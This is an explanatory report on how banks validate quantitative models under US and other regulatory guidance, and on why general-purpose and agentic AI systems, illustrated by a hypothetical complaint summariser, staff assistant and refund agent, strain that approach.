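# Bank model validation and general-purpose AI systems

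## How banks validate a model, and why a fixed use matters

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to work out how much capital they need against losses. Model validation is the checking a bank does before and during its use of such a model. It is part of model risk management (MRM), the policies and checks a bank uses to limit harm from models that are wrong or misused. The practice developed for models with one narrow job. Banks now also buy AI systems that can summarise a letter, translate a contract or write a computer program, depending on what the user types, so a validator has no single job to test them against.

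### The 2011 guidance

For fifteen years, US banks based their approach to validation on the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. In April 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced, the three agencies replaced it with guidance that does not cover generative or agentic AI. The new guidance keeps most of the old vocabulary, so the 2011 definitions are still the place to start.

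By 2011 banks were applying models to more complex products and more ambitious tasks, such as measuring risk across an entire firm. New capital rules, which followed the work of the Basel Committee, an international body of supervisors, encouraged this. Banks also extended their use of scoring models, from helping with decisions on single loans to estimating the risk of whole portfolios and calculating regulatory capital. The OCC (2006), in the programme of a workshop on these models, had already concluded that the new uses raised model risk and that banks had to put more weight on validation. Its 2000 bulletin had concentrated on validation, while the 2011 guidance also covers how banks build, use and govern models. The agencies do not mention the 2008 financial crisis in the guidance, but they warn that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good times.

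The Federal Reserve and OCC define a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. The output has to be a number, although the inputs may be matters of judgement. They define model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank bases its decisions on outputs that are "incorrect or misused". Incorrect outputs come from mistakes in the theory, the data or the code. Misuse happens when somebody applies the outputs to a product or market that the developers did not have in mind, and it can cause harm even if the model is sound and its numbers are accurate. Inspecting the model alone will not reveal misuse, so the validator has to know what the model is for.

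That is why the agencies want development to begin with "a clear statement of purpose". A model's intended use is the written statement of what it is for. Validation means checking that the model performs as expected for that use, and finding its limits. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, as in the 2011 text, the agencies start from a statement of purpose. They warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose brings additional uncertainty and risk.

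Validation has three parts. To judge conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and the evidence the developers left. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, which follows approval, the bank checks that the model still performs and that staff still use it as approved. The 2011 guidance also called for a review of every model at least once a year.

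The agencies' guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. They also expected each bank to keep an inventory of all its models, recording each one's purpose, its actual or expected usage and any restrictions on it, with a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation. Many banks also give each model a risk rating, or tier. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners that the OCC withdrew in April 2026, banks often base these ratings on a model's complexity, uncertainty and materiality, and typically use them to decide how often and how thoroughly to validate the model.

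### A credit scorecard from start to finish

A credit scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant, such as time in business or past missed payments, and adds them up. On most scorecards, a higher total means a safer borrower. A hypothetical bank might state its scorecard's intended use in one sentence: rank applications from established small businesses in five states, for loans of up to $250,000, by the chance that the borrower falls 90 days behind within 24 months, and decline those that score below 200. Nearly everything the validator does afterwards depends on some phrase in that sentence.

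The developers use the statement to choose which past loans to learn from. They need loans of that size, made to firms of that kind in those states, and old enough for 24 months to have passed. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a credit card examination manual that dates from 2007, the sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. If 4 percent of this bank's loans go bad, it needs 25,000 past loans to find 1,000 bad ones. The OCC noted in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin to national banks, that in parts of the small business loan market even a large lender may need several quarters or years to collect enough bad loans to evaluate a model.

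The rejected applicants have no repayment record, so the developers have to infer how they would have behaved. A validator judging conceptual soundness will want to see how they made that inference. The validator also asks whether each fact on the card has an understandable link to repayment and whether the law allows the bank to use it (the bank can't use race, for example). Another question is whether the 25,000 old loans resemble the applications the bank gets today. The FDIC says, for instance, that a bank that lends to subprime borrowers should not rely on a card whose developers studied only prime ones.

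The validator then tests the model against outcomes. The developers have usually held back some loans from their own sample, but those loans were exposed to the same economic conditions as the rest. An out-of-time test uses loans from a different period, and the Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept held-back samples as a substitute for it. Suppose the validator scores 10,000 loans that the bank made in the following year. Loan officers approved them by hand before the scorecard existed, so some score below 200.

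| Score | Loans | Predicted to go bad | Went bad | Actual bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 230 | 11.5% |
| 200–219 | 3,000 | 120 | 135 | 4.5% |
| 220–239 | 3,000 | 60 | 66 | 2.2% |
| 240 and above | 2,000 | 20 | 24 | 1.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 455 | 4.6% |

The card ranked the loans well. A common measure of ranking is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic, the widest gap between the share of bad loans and the share of good loans that fall below any one score. According to OCC training slides (2006), K-S reaches 100 when the scores separate all the defaulters from everyone else. Here the gap is widest at a score of 200, below which fall 230 of the 455 bad loans (50.5 percent) and 1,770 of the 9,545 good ones (18.5 percent). The K-S is therefore 32, compared with the 31 that the card's predictions imply. The card did worse as a forecast, since 14 percent more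 loans went bad than it predicted.

Which of the two errors matters depends on the intended use. Say a good loan earns the bank $2,500 and a bad one costs it $40,000. The bank then breaks even at 16 good loans for each bad one, a bad rate of 5.9 percent. In the 200–219 band the rate is 4.5 percent, and lending there earns about $1.8 million. Lending below 200 loses about $4.8 million. The cut-off is therefore sensible, and the card passes for approving and declining loans. If the bank wanted to use the same scores to set interest rates or loss reserves, it would first need to fix the 14 percent shortfall, which a validator who looked only at K-S would have missed.

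A weakness of scorecards is that they can still rank borrowers correctly when their estimates of default rates are wrong. In the 1997 bulletin, the OCC described a scorecard on which a score of 200 first meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later only 30. Bad accounts at that score rose from about 164 in 10,000 to about 323, but the scorecard still placed safer applicants above riskier ones. Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues (2007), in *Development and Validation of Credit-Scoring Models*, built bankcard scorecards on a large OCC database and found that the usual methods ranked borrowers robustly into the near future but were likely to fail at estimating default rates. For corporate loans, Jacobs (2022), in *Validation of corporate probability of default models considering alternative use cases*, treated underwriting and early warning as separate uses and examined which parts of validation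 deserve emphasis in each.

The intended use also determines when the validator can stop testing. With 3,000 loans in the 200–219 band, chance alone moves the measured bad rate by about 0.4 of a percentage point (one standard error). The break-even rate is 1.4 points away from the measured rate, so another 3,000 loans would sharpen the estimate without changing the decision. This calculation assumes that loans fail independently, which they do not in a recession, so a careful validator would also want data from a recession year.

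The bank approves the card with the limits in the statement, which are five states, a loan size of $250,000 and a cut-off score of 200. It may also cap overrides, for example by letting loan officers approve no more than 5 percent of the applicants who score below 200. The size limit has a precedent in the 1997 bulletin, where the OCC doubted that a bank could safely use a card built for business loans under $250,000 to score applicants for $1 million loans. The OCC did allow a bank to use an existing card in a new market as a "second-best approach" if the bank first analysed how closely the new applicants resembled the old ones, and then ran a fuller check before launch or soon after, for example within three months. MRM has therefore always had a way to handle new uses, but it handles them one at a time, and each use has its own population and will produce outcome data.

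Monitoring is harder because outcomes arrive slowly. By the OCC's estimate, it can take 18 to 24 months for a bank to learn whether the borrowers it accepted were creditworthy. In the meantime, the bank can track who applies, often with the population stability index. For each score band, the bank subtracts the old share of applicants from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of the results. Suppose the applicants in the development sample split 25, 30, 27 and 18 percent across the four bands, and this quarter's applicants split 40, 30, 19 and 11 percent. The index is 0.13. If the bank has set its threshold at 0.10, it sends the card back to the validator. A second threshold might apply to the bad rate in the 200–219 band, set at 5.5 percent, just below the rate at which the band loses money. When a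 threshold is crossed, the easiest response is to raise the cut-off. The OCC's figures suggest that a new card may take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

Without a statement of the model's intended use, a validator could still compute a K-S statistic or a stability index, but would have no way to choose which loans to compute it on or to tell a tolerable result from a bad one.

### Systems that arrive without a fixed use

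A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt or prompt it to do many tasks. A general-purpose system is a product, such as an office chat assistant, that is built on a foundation model and lets its users choose the task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the wider term "general-purpose AI" to models and systems that can perform "a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". The report adds that people frequently adapt these models and systems to particular domains. So a bank can put a general-purpose model to a specific use, and many of the products it buys will use one in this way.

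Validation is harder when a model has an unbounded use domain, which is a set of possible uses and inputs that nobody can list or sample before deployment. Being able to sample matters more than being able to list. A bank can't list its future loan applicants, but last year's applicants are a fair sample of next year's until the stability index shows otherwise.

Three hypothetical systems, all built on the same vendor's foundation model, show how much this varies within one bank.

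The complaint summariser's only task is to read each customer complaint, about 20,000 a month, and write a short summary for the employee who will handle it.

The staff assistant is a chat window available to 40,000 employees, who decide what to ask it. They send it 2 million requests a month, about 50 each.

The refund agent handles requests from customers who want a fee back. About 10,000 customers ask each month, for $40 on average. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. This one looks up the account, reads the bank's refund policy, asks the customer questions if needed, and can issue the refund itself.

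Because the three systems share a vendor's model, a fault in that model can affect all of them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC were already concerned about models with "common assumptions, data, or methodologies", and wanted banks to consider aggregate risk as well as the risk from each model. The three systems otherwise have little in common, and the label "general-purpose AI" conflates four properties that a validator has to distinguish.

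| | Scorecard | Complaint summariser | Staff assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many uses | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unlimited inputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses invented after approval | Only if the bank extends the card | Only if the bank extends the tool | Yes, by any user | Only if the bank adds tools or tasks |
| Freedom to act | No | No | No | Yes |

Having many uses mainly makes validation more expensive. If the staff assistant offered a menu of 50 tasks and refused everything else, the bank could write a statement of intended use, collect a test sample and set a threshold for each task. The inventory and the validation budget would grow, but the bank could validate each task much as it validates the scorecard.

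A scorecard with ten questions and five possible answers to each allows almost 10 million combinations, but a validator can read all 50 cells of its scoring table. A complaint summariser has unlimited possible inputs, and the foundation model behind it has no such table. Small changes in a letter's wording may change the summary in ways that nobody predicted. But because the summariser's use is fixed, the bank can draw 1,000 of last year's complaints at random, have experienced staff grade the summaries, and decide in advance which mistakes are serious, such as leaving out a customer's allegation of fraud. The result holds for next year's letters as long as they resemble last year's, an assumption the scorecard also needed.

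When a model can act, its errors matter more and can become more likely. An employee reads the summary before anything happens to the customer, and may notice that something is missing. When the refund agent makes a mistake, the money has already gone out. The agent also works through a series of steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. If it gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes only 82 percent of its cases without an error. An agent can still have a narrow purpose. The refund agent's job can be described in one sentence, and the bank can test it on past refund requests, although it has to check the actions taken along the way as well as the final answer.

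The scorecard method is harder to apply to uses that people invent after approval. Suppose that in March a loan officer finds that the staff assistant can compare a borrower's accounts with the conditions in a loan agreement, and that by June 40 colleagues rely on it to do so. Nobody had thought of this task when the bank approved the assistant. The bank had no past cases to sample, no agreed standard for a correct answer, and no estimate of what a missed breach would cost. It may not even know about the new use, because the loan officer only had to type a different request. To score $1 million loans with the old scorecard, somebody would have to get a lending system changed, and the risk department would have a fair chance of hearing about it.

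Even once the assistant is running, a random sample of requests can easily miss rare tasks. A task that accounts for one request in 100,000 comes up about 20 times a month at this bank, and a validator who pulls 1,000 requests at random has roughly a 1 percent chance of seeing it. That hardly matters if the task is drafting birthday messages, but if it is checking loan conditions, 20 unexamined answers a month may feed into decisions on large loans. A pilot before launch gives the validator some real requests to study, but only those the pilot's users thought to make during that period.

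## Which US supervisory texts cover the system

A validator needs to know which supervisory text applies to a system before testing it. The 2026 guidance covers the credit scorecard but not the complaint summariser, the staff assistant or the refund agent. If the bank has a national charter, OCC examiners will review those three using a framework from November 2026. State examiners have their own playbook for state-chartered banks. No federal text prescribes how the bank should validate these three systems.

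### The position before 2026

Under the 2011 guidance, a method was a model only if its output was a number, so a bank could reasonably decide that a text-writing AI tool was not a model. In its 2021 handbook, the OCC told examiners that the controls on an AI system should match the risk of the function it supported, whether or not the bank classed the system as a model. A bank that kept its chatbot out of the model inventory would still have to show an examiner some controls, though not necessarily a validation.

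When the OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026, it also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models banks use to detect money laundering.

### The 2026 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC, now joined by the FDIC, kept the core of the 2011 definition, under which a model turns data into quantitative estimates. But the method now has to be "complex", and the theory behind it has to be statistical, economic or financial. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software without such a theory behind it. A regression that estimates the chance of fraud is therefore a model, while a rule that blocks every card payment above $5,000 from an unfamiliar phone is not. The scorecard almost certainly remains a model because its developers used statistics to choose the points, even though using it takes only addition.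 The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), interprets the change as an attempt to cover fewer systems and to help banks that were unsure about particular tools.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and OCC set no threshold in their 2011 guidance, and the FDIC chose $1 billion when it adopted that guidance in 2017. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that $30 billion appears to match the OCC's upper limit for supervising a bank as a community bank. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it has many complex models or does business that community banks traditionally don't. The bank in the three cases, with 40,000 employees, would be well above the threshold.

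The guidance also has a weaker status than its predecessor. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and they dropped the call for a yearly review of every model. The 2011 guidance was formally nonbinding too, but the agencies had tied parts of it to "supervisory expectations", so a bank could not be sure how an examiner would treat departures from it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 text was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

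In a footnote, the agencies warn that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that the bank never tested its scorecard on loans from a different period can't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance, and would have to argue that lending on an untested scorecard is unsafe.

In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They say each bank should use its own approach to risk and governance to choose controls for tools the guidance does not cover. They confirm that the guidance's principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so a machine-learning fraud detector that outputs a probability is in scope. The summariser and the assistant are out of scope because they generate text,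 and the refund agent is out of scope because it is both generative and agentic. Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote as leaving these tools subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general.

The agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic", so some systems are hard to classify. Suppose the bank uses a foundation model to read a small firm's accounts and return a single number, the chance that the firm will default. This system does the same job as the scorecard, and a validator could test it on the same 10,000 loans. But it runs on generative AI, so the footnote seems to exclude it.

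A bank might also use a foundation model to produce an input for its scorecard, such as the number of late payments a firm admits to in its letters. The scorecard is still in scope and its validator still has to judge its data, so the validator has to check the generative tool as a source of data. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, describes auditors already following a chain of this kind from a generative AI tool, through a bank's credit models, to its reserves for expected loan losses.

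### Whether text output would count without the footnote

Even without footnote 3, the definition would probably exclude a system that only writes text, because a summary of a complaint, for example, is not a quantitative estimate.

The footnote is the best evidence that the definition could cover language models, since the agencies had little reason to exclude systems that their definition could never have covered. But they may simply have wanted to settle the doubt. A language model can also be described as a statistical method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, because it calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, and software then picks one. However, the agencies tie model risk to decisions that a bank makes based on a model's output, and here the employee acts on the summary and the bank never uses the probabilities.

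Small design changes would alter the answer. If the summariser also scored each complaint's urgency from 1 to 100, and staff handled the highest scores first, the summariser would be producing a number that the bank acts on. The refund agent pays out money, but it looks up the fee in the customer's account rather than estimating it. If it also estimated the chance that a customer's story was false, and refused refunds when that chance was above 70 percent, it would look much more like a model.

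The staff assistant does not fit the definition of a model well. Most of its 2 million monthly requests are for text. But an analyst might also ask it how likely a borrower is to miss a payment, and it would function as a model for that request. The bank would then have to apply the definition to each request, and it can't list requests in its inventory before staff make them.

The numerical test is also a poor measure of how much harm an error could do. An urgency score that is off by five points may delay a reply by an hour, while a summary that omits an allegation of fraud may mean that nobody investigates it.

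### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a supervisory framework for its examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the federal government's new name for AI, following an executive order. The framework covers AI in everyday banking, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC explains in the first footnote that the principles of the 2026 guidance apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is therefore "more applicable to generative and agentic SI", which the agencies had left out in April. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a human reviewed and approved the content.

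The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are to look more closely at more important uses of AI, but they should not treat AI as its own risk category. Banks need not decide separately how much AI risk they are willing to take. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the framework still gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. A validator can use it to prepare for an examination.

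The OCC groups sixteen components of control under six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the refund agent, using illustrative questions that do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it refund any fee, or only some? |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | How much of the $400,000 that customers request each month could it pay out by mistake? |
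| Control | What prevents improper or unsafe actions | Does anyone approve a refund before the money leaves? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Which executive receives the error reports? |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Can staff switch the agent off and handle 10,000 requests by hand? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Has anyone outside the project team tried to get an improper refund? |

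Model risk management (MRM) is one component of the control pillar. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC considers that certain MRM principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the use, based on the potential consequences, how fast the system changes, whether the same input can produce different outputs, and how far the bank relies on outside or continuously updated models.

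For the summariser, the main adjustment might be how often the bank validates it. If the vendor changes the foundation model every six weeks, an annual validation will miss about eight versions. The bank would do better to keep a fixed set of 1,000 complaints and rerun the summariser on them after each change. The validator might also run each complaint several times, because one good summary does not guarantee that the next will be good.

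Scope matters more for the staff assistant. The bank could validate its use for comparing accounts with loan agreements but not its use for birthday messages, provided that the bank knows about both. The team that built the summariser might run the routine retests, while the bank saves its independent experts for the refund agent. The OCC suggests that higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation, so a bank that adapts its checks may have to make some stricter.

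This flexibility suits three systems that differ so much, but the framework sets no minimum for validation. A project manager who wants to launch on Monday can argue that a light check by the development team is a reasonable adaptation. The validator can disagree, but can't cite a line in the framework that settles the matter.

The OCC also departs from the April definition on simple software. The 2026 guidance excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, regardless of how much money the software can move. But the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

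### State examiners and questions from federal supervisors

The OCC framework is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. State-chartered banks answer to their state's regulator, and also to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. On 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC acted, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an "AI Supervisory Framework" for state examiners. Its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the framework as a resource for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms.

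According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the playbook sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Pape puts the share of US banks under state supervision at about 79 percent by number, though several of the largest banks have national charters. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the playbook also covers the generative systems that remain outside federal model-risk guidance. If the bank in the three cases had a state charter, its examiners could ask about all three systems.

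By June 2026, before the OCC gave them a framework, federal examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *U.S. Banking Regulators Expand AI Supervision*, an article summary from Schneider Downs, lists what they want to see, including human oversight of automated processes, control over AI vendors, and the ability to suspend or disable AI functions. It describes regulators as applying their existing guidance on model risk, operational resilience and consumer protection. Given footnote 3, the model-risk guidance can apply to generative AI only by analogy.

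By October the questions had become more specific. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models. Three people said the questions included whether a bank deploys Chinese-developed technology, whether it uses AI agents in cyber defence, and whether it can control increasingly autonomous systems. A validator who had only measured the refund agent's accuracy could not answer any of these questions. The bank would need to know where the foundation model came from and whether somebody can stop the agent halfway through a payment. The agencies' proposed guidance on third parties is relevant to the model's origin.

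### The request for information

When the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, they said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies would use it to gather evidence and opinions from banks and the public before deciding what to do next. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, more than seven months later.

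The delay matters because, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, the agencies adopted the 2026 guidance without first seeking comment on a draft. The request would have given banks an obvious place to describe how they handle systems that the guidance leaves out. The OCC plans to revise its examiner framework in response to feedback, but that framework is only one agency's document.

### Competing explanations for the exclusion

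The agencies' only stated reason for leaving out generative and agentic AI is that the technology is new and changes quickly. Commentators disagree about what else motivated the decision.

*Regulatory silence*, the June article in American Banker, calls the exclusion an "honest acknowledgment" that the old method doesn't fit. A bank can understand a credit model's behaviour before using it. But generative tools change when their vendors update them, and people apply them to problems the developers never anticipated, so the article argues that validating them before deployment is "nearly impossible".

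That is a fair description of the staff assistant, but it is too strong for the summariser, which a validator can test on last year's complaints before launch. The footnote excludes both because the agencies defined the exclusion by technology. If they had mainly been worried about open-ended use, they could have excluded only systems without a fixed purpose, and the guidance would still cover the summariser. The OCC's later advice that MRM principles may be instructive also suggests that its staff do not think the method is useless here.

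Others see the exclusion as relief from regulatory burden, and much of the April package supports that reading. The agencies narrowed the definition, raised the size threshold and ruled out criticism for non-compliance. Sullivan & Cromwell expects the changes to reduce compliance costs. Senior officials have made similar arguments. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a speech in which a regulator argued that "supervisory guidance should not be a barrier" to banks trying new tools.

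The American Bankers Association and 21 state associations had called for updated model risk management (MRM) guidance in a response to the Treasury, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Associations Urge Federal AI Law to Supersede State Laws*. They also wanted any federal AI law to override state laws so that banks would not face duplicate rules. They cited privacy regulation as a precedent, saying unclear rules there had confused banks, protected consumers inconsistently and been expensive to follow.

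The case for lighter rules has some merit. Even the critical article *Regulators' guidance* accepts that applying the 2011 text rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. *Regulatory silence* adds that attackers use AI without waiting for validation, so a bank that delays its defensive tools may be less safe. This is a good argument for a tool that searches the bank's own software for flaws, but a weak one for the refund agent, where another month's delay mainly costs the bank another month of staff time. The 2026 guidance also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a covered model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting the use or monitoring it more closely.

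The relief may also be smaller than it looks. *Regulators' guidance*, a contributed piece in American Banker, supports removing a framework that doesn't fit but objects to removing it "without replacing it". Examiners will still ask how the bank tests and monitors its generative AI, who challenges it, and which named person is accountable for each agent. The old guidance let a bank answer in terms that it and its examiners both knew, but now the bank has to design and defend its own standard.

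A third explanation, that the agencies are pausing while the technology changes, is closest to what they have said. They cited rapid change and promised to gather information, and the OCC calls its examiner framework a "living document". The April package suggests that they also wanted to reduce burdens, which is compatible with a pause. But the longer they go without issuing the request for information, the more the pause looks like settled policy. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that some state attorneys general do not want to wait and have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance.

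Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools, without new rules, to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. The usefulness of those tools depends partly on what examiners may do about the problems they find, and regulators have recently tightened those limits. After a joint final rule, the OCC revised its enforcement policy and its policy on "Matters Requiring Attention", the notices that tell a bank to correct a practice. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the stated aim is to concentrate on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. The OCC may still escalate against a large bank over practices that it would tolerate at a community bank.

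In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

An examiner might discover, for example, that 40 loan officers rely on the staff assistant to compare borrowers' accounts with their loan agreements, and that nobody has tested it for this. The examiner could not criticize the bank for the missing validation alone, because the 2026 guidance does not cover the assistant and is not enforceable anyway. The examiner would have to show that the practice materially affects the bank's safety, probably before any loan has gone wrong. With a scorecard, the bank's own default data would eventually help show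 this, but nobody is collecting equivalent data on the loan officers' new use of the assistant.

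## How the UK, Canada, Singapore and the EU cover it

The US agencies left generative AI out of their model guidance, but other jurisdictions have addressed it. The UK and Canada treat it as another kind of model. Singapore has written separate guidelines for AI, and the EU has passed a law under which a firm's duties depend largely on what its AI system is for.

To compare the four jurisdictions, suppose the bank in the three cases also gives the staff assistant to employees in London, Toronto, Singapore and Frankfurt. Validators in each city need to know whether to put the assistant in the inventory, whether to list its uses, who must validate it, and what to do when a loan officer finds a new use for it.

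### The UK

The main UK text on model risk is *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its five principles cover model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and steps to limit the harm from weak models. They took effect on 17 May 2024.

The principles apply only to UK-incorporated firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. In those firms, they also cover models used for many other purposes. Technical officers at the Bank of England confirmed this to an author on the blog of UK Finance, a trade association. A London subsidiary with the permission therefore has to consider its AI assistant for staff under the principles, while a rival without the permission could give the same assistant to just as many people and not be covered. The permission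 is a reasonable sign that a bank depends on complex models, but a poor indicator of how much it uses AI.

The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. A model must still be a quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory, but its output can be qualitative. This removes the main reason to exclude systems that write text. The complaint summariser and the staff assistant probably both count as models. The PRA also expects banks to consider similar controls for rule-based methods that have a material effect on decisions, even if they are not models.

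The PRA did not write this definition with chat assistants in mind. Its 2022 consultation on the principles closed about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The PRA did ask respondents about AI and machine learning. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the PRA policy statement that summarises the replies, reports that 11 of the 26 responses answered that question.

The bank would probably have to put the assistant in its inventory. The PRA expects an inventory entry to give the model's intended use, compare it with the actual use, and state the limits within which the model should perform acceptably. This is easy for the scorecard but harder for the assistant. If the bank describes the assistant's intended use as "general office work", that includes checking loan agreements, so the comparison with actual use shows no discrepancy. If the bank writes "drafting text and searching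 internal documents", the loan officers have gone beyond the intended use, but the inventory will show this only if somebody finds out and records it.

The bank's independent validators have to check the assistant themselves rather than just accept the vendor's tests, because the PRA expects a bank to validate its own use of a vendor's model. If the loan officers want to keep using the assistant for the new task before the validators have examined it, the bank should treat that use as an exception that needs formal approval.

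### Canada

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has explicitly included AI in its model rules. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers foreign bank branches as well as Canadian banks and insurers. OSFI first proposed a 12-month transition, and some respondents asked for three years. OSFI chose the 2027 date, noting that many institutions had already begun the work.

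The old version of E-23 covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the law firm DWW. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results". Its definition of a model, as quoted in Torkin Manes' *OSFI’s New Guideline for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Management*, includes the application of "judgmental assumptions" as well as statistical techniques and AI. A simple rule for blocking card payments, which the US guidance excludes, could therefore be a model in Canada because it applies somebody's judgement to input data.

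Respondents complained that the definition was too broad, and OSFI replied that it had left it broad intentionally. OSFI expects institutions to apply the guideline in proportion to their size, risk and complexity. The broad definition is clearly better for systems near the boundary, because under E-23 a foundation model that estimates a firm's chance of default is a model just as the scorecard is. A bank therefore can't escape the rules by switching technology, which seems possible under the US footnote.

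Under a broad definition, the bank has to sort many more tools by risk. OSFI expects an inventory of models whose risk is more than negligible, and the staff assistant is hard to rate. Most requests to it could do little harm, so a bank that rated it by the typical request might leave it out. But in OSFI's *Backgrounder* on the guideline, model risk includes adverse outcomes from the "use" of a model as well as from its design. The bank would do better to rate the assistant by the most harmful use the bank has not blocked, which would put the assistant in the inventory.

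The inventory entry should describe the assistant's purpose, but the bank would still have to decide how narrowly to define each use. OSFI expects a reviewer independent of the developers to assess the model. A review that covered drafting and searching would provide no evidence about loan agreements, so the new task should trigger another review, in proportion to the task's risk. As in the UK, someone would first have to tell the reviewer about the new task.

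### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, began in mid-2024 by reviewing how banks managed AI model risk. It published the good practices that December, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024) reports. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) covers how banks identify, list and validate AI, with separate sections on generative AI and third-party AI. Banks commonly used peer review for lower-risk AI and independent validation for the rest.

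MAS then proposed guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A validator in Singapore therefore does not need to decide whether a summary counts as an estimate to know that the guidelines apply.

Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines, which cover oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They should meet Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls over the AI life cycle, from development to monitoring, and the capabilities a firm needs, by 7 October 2028. So a bank may have to know what AI it uses a year before it has to apply all the controls. MAS also plans to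 consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents.

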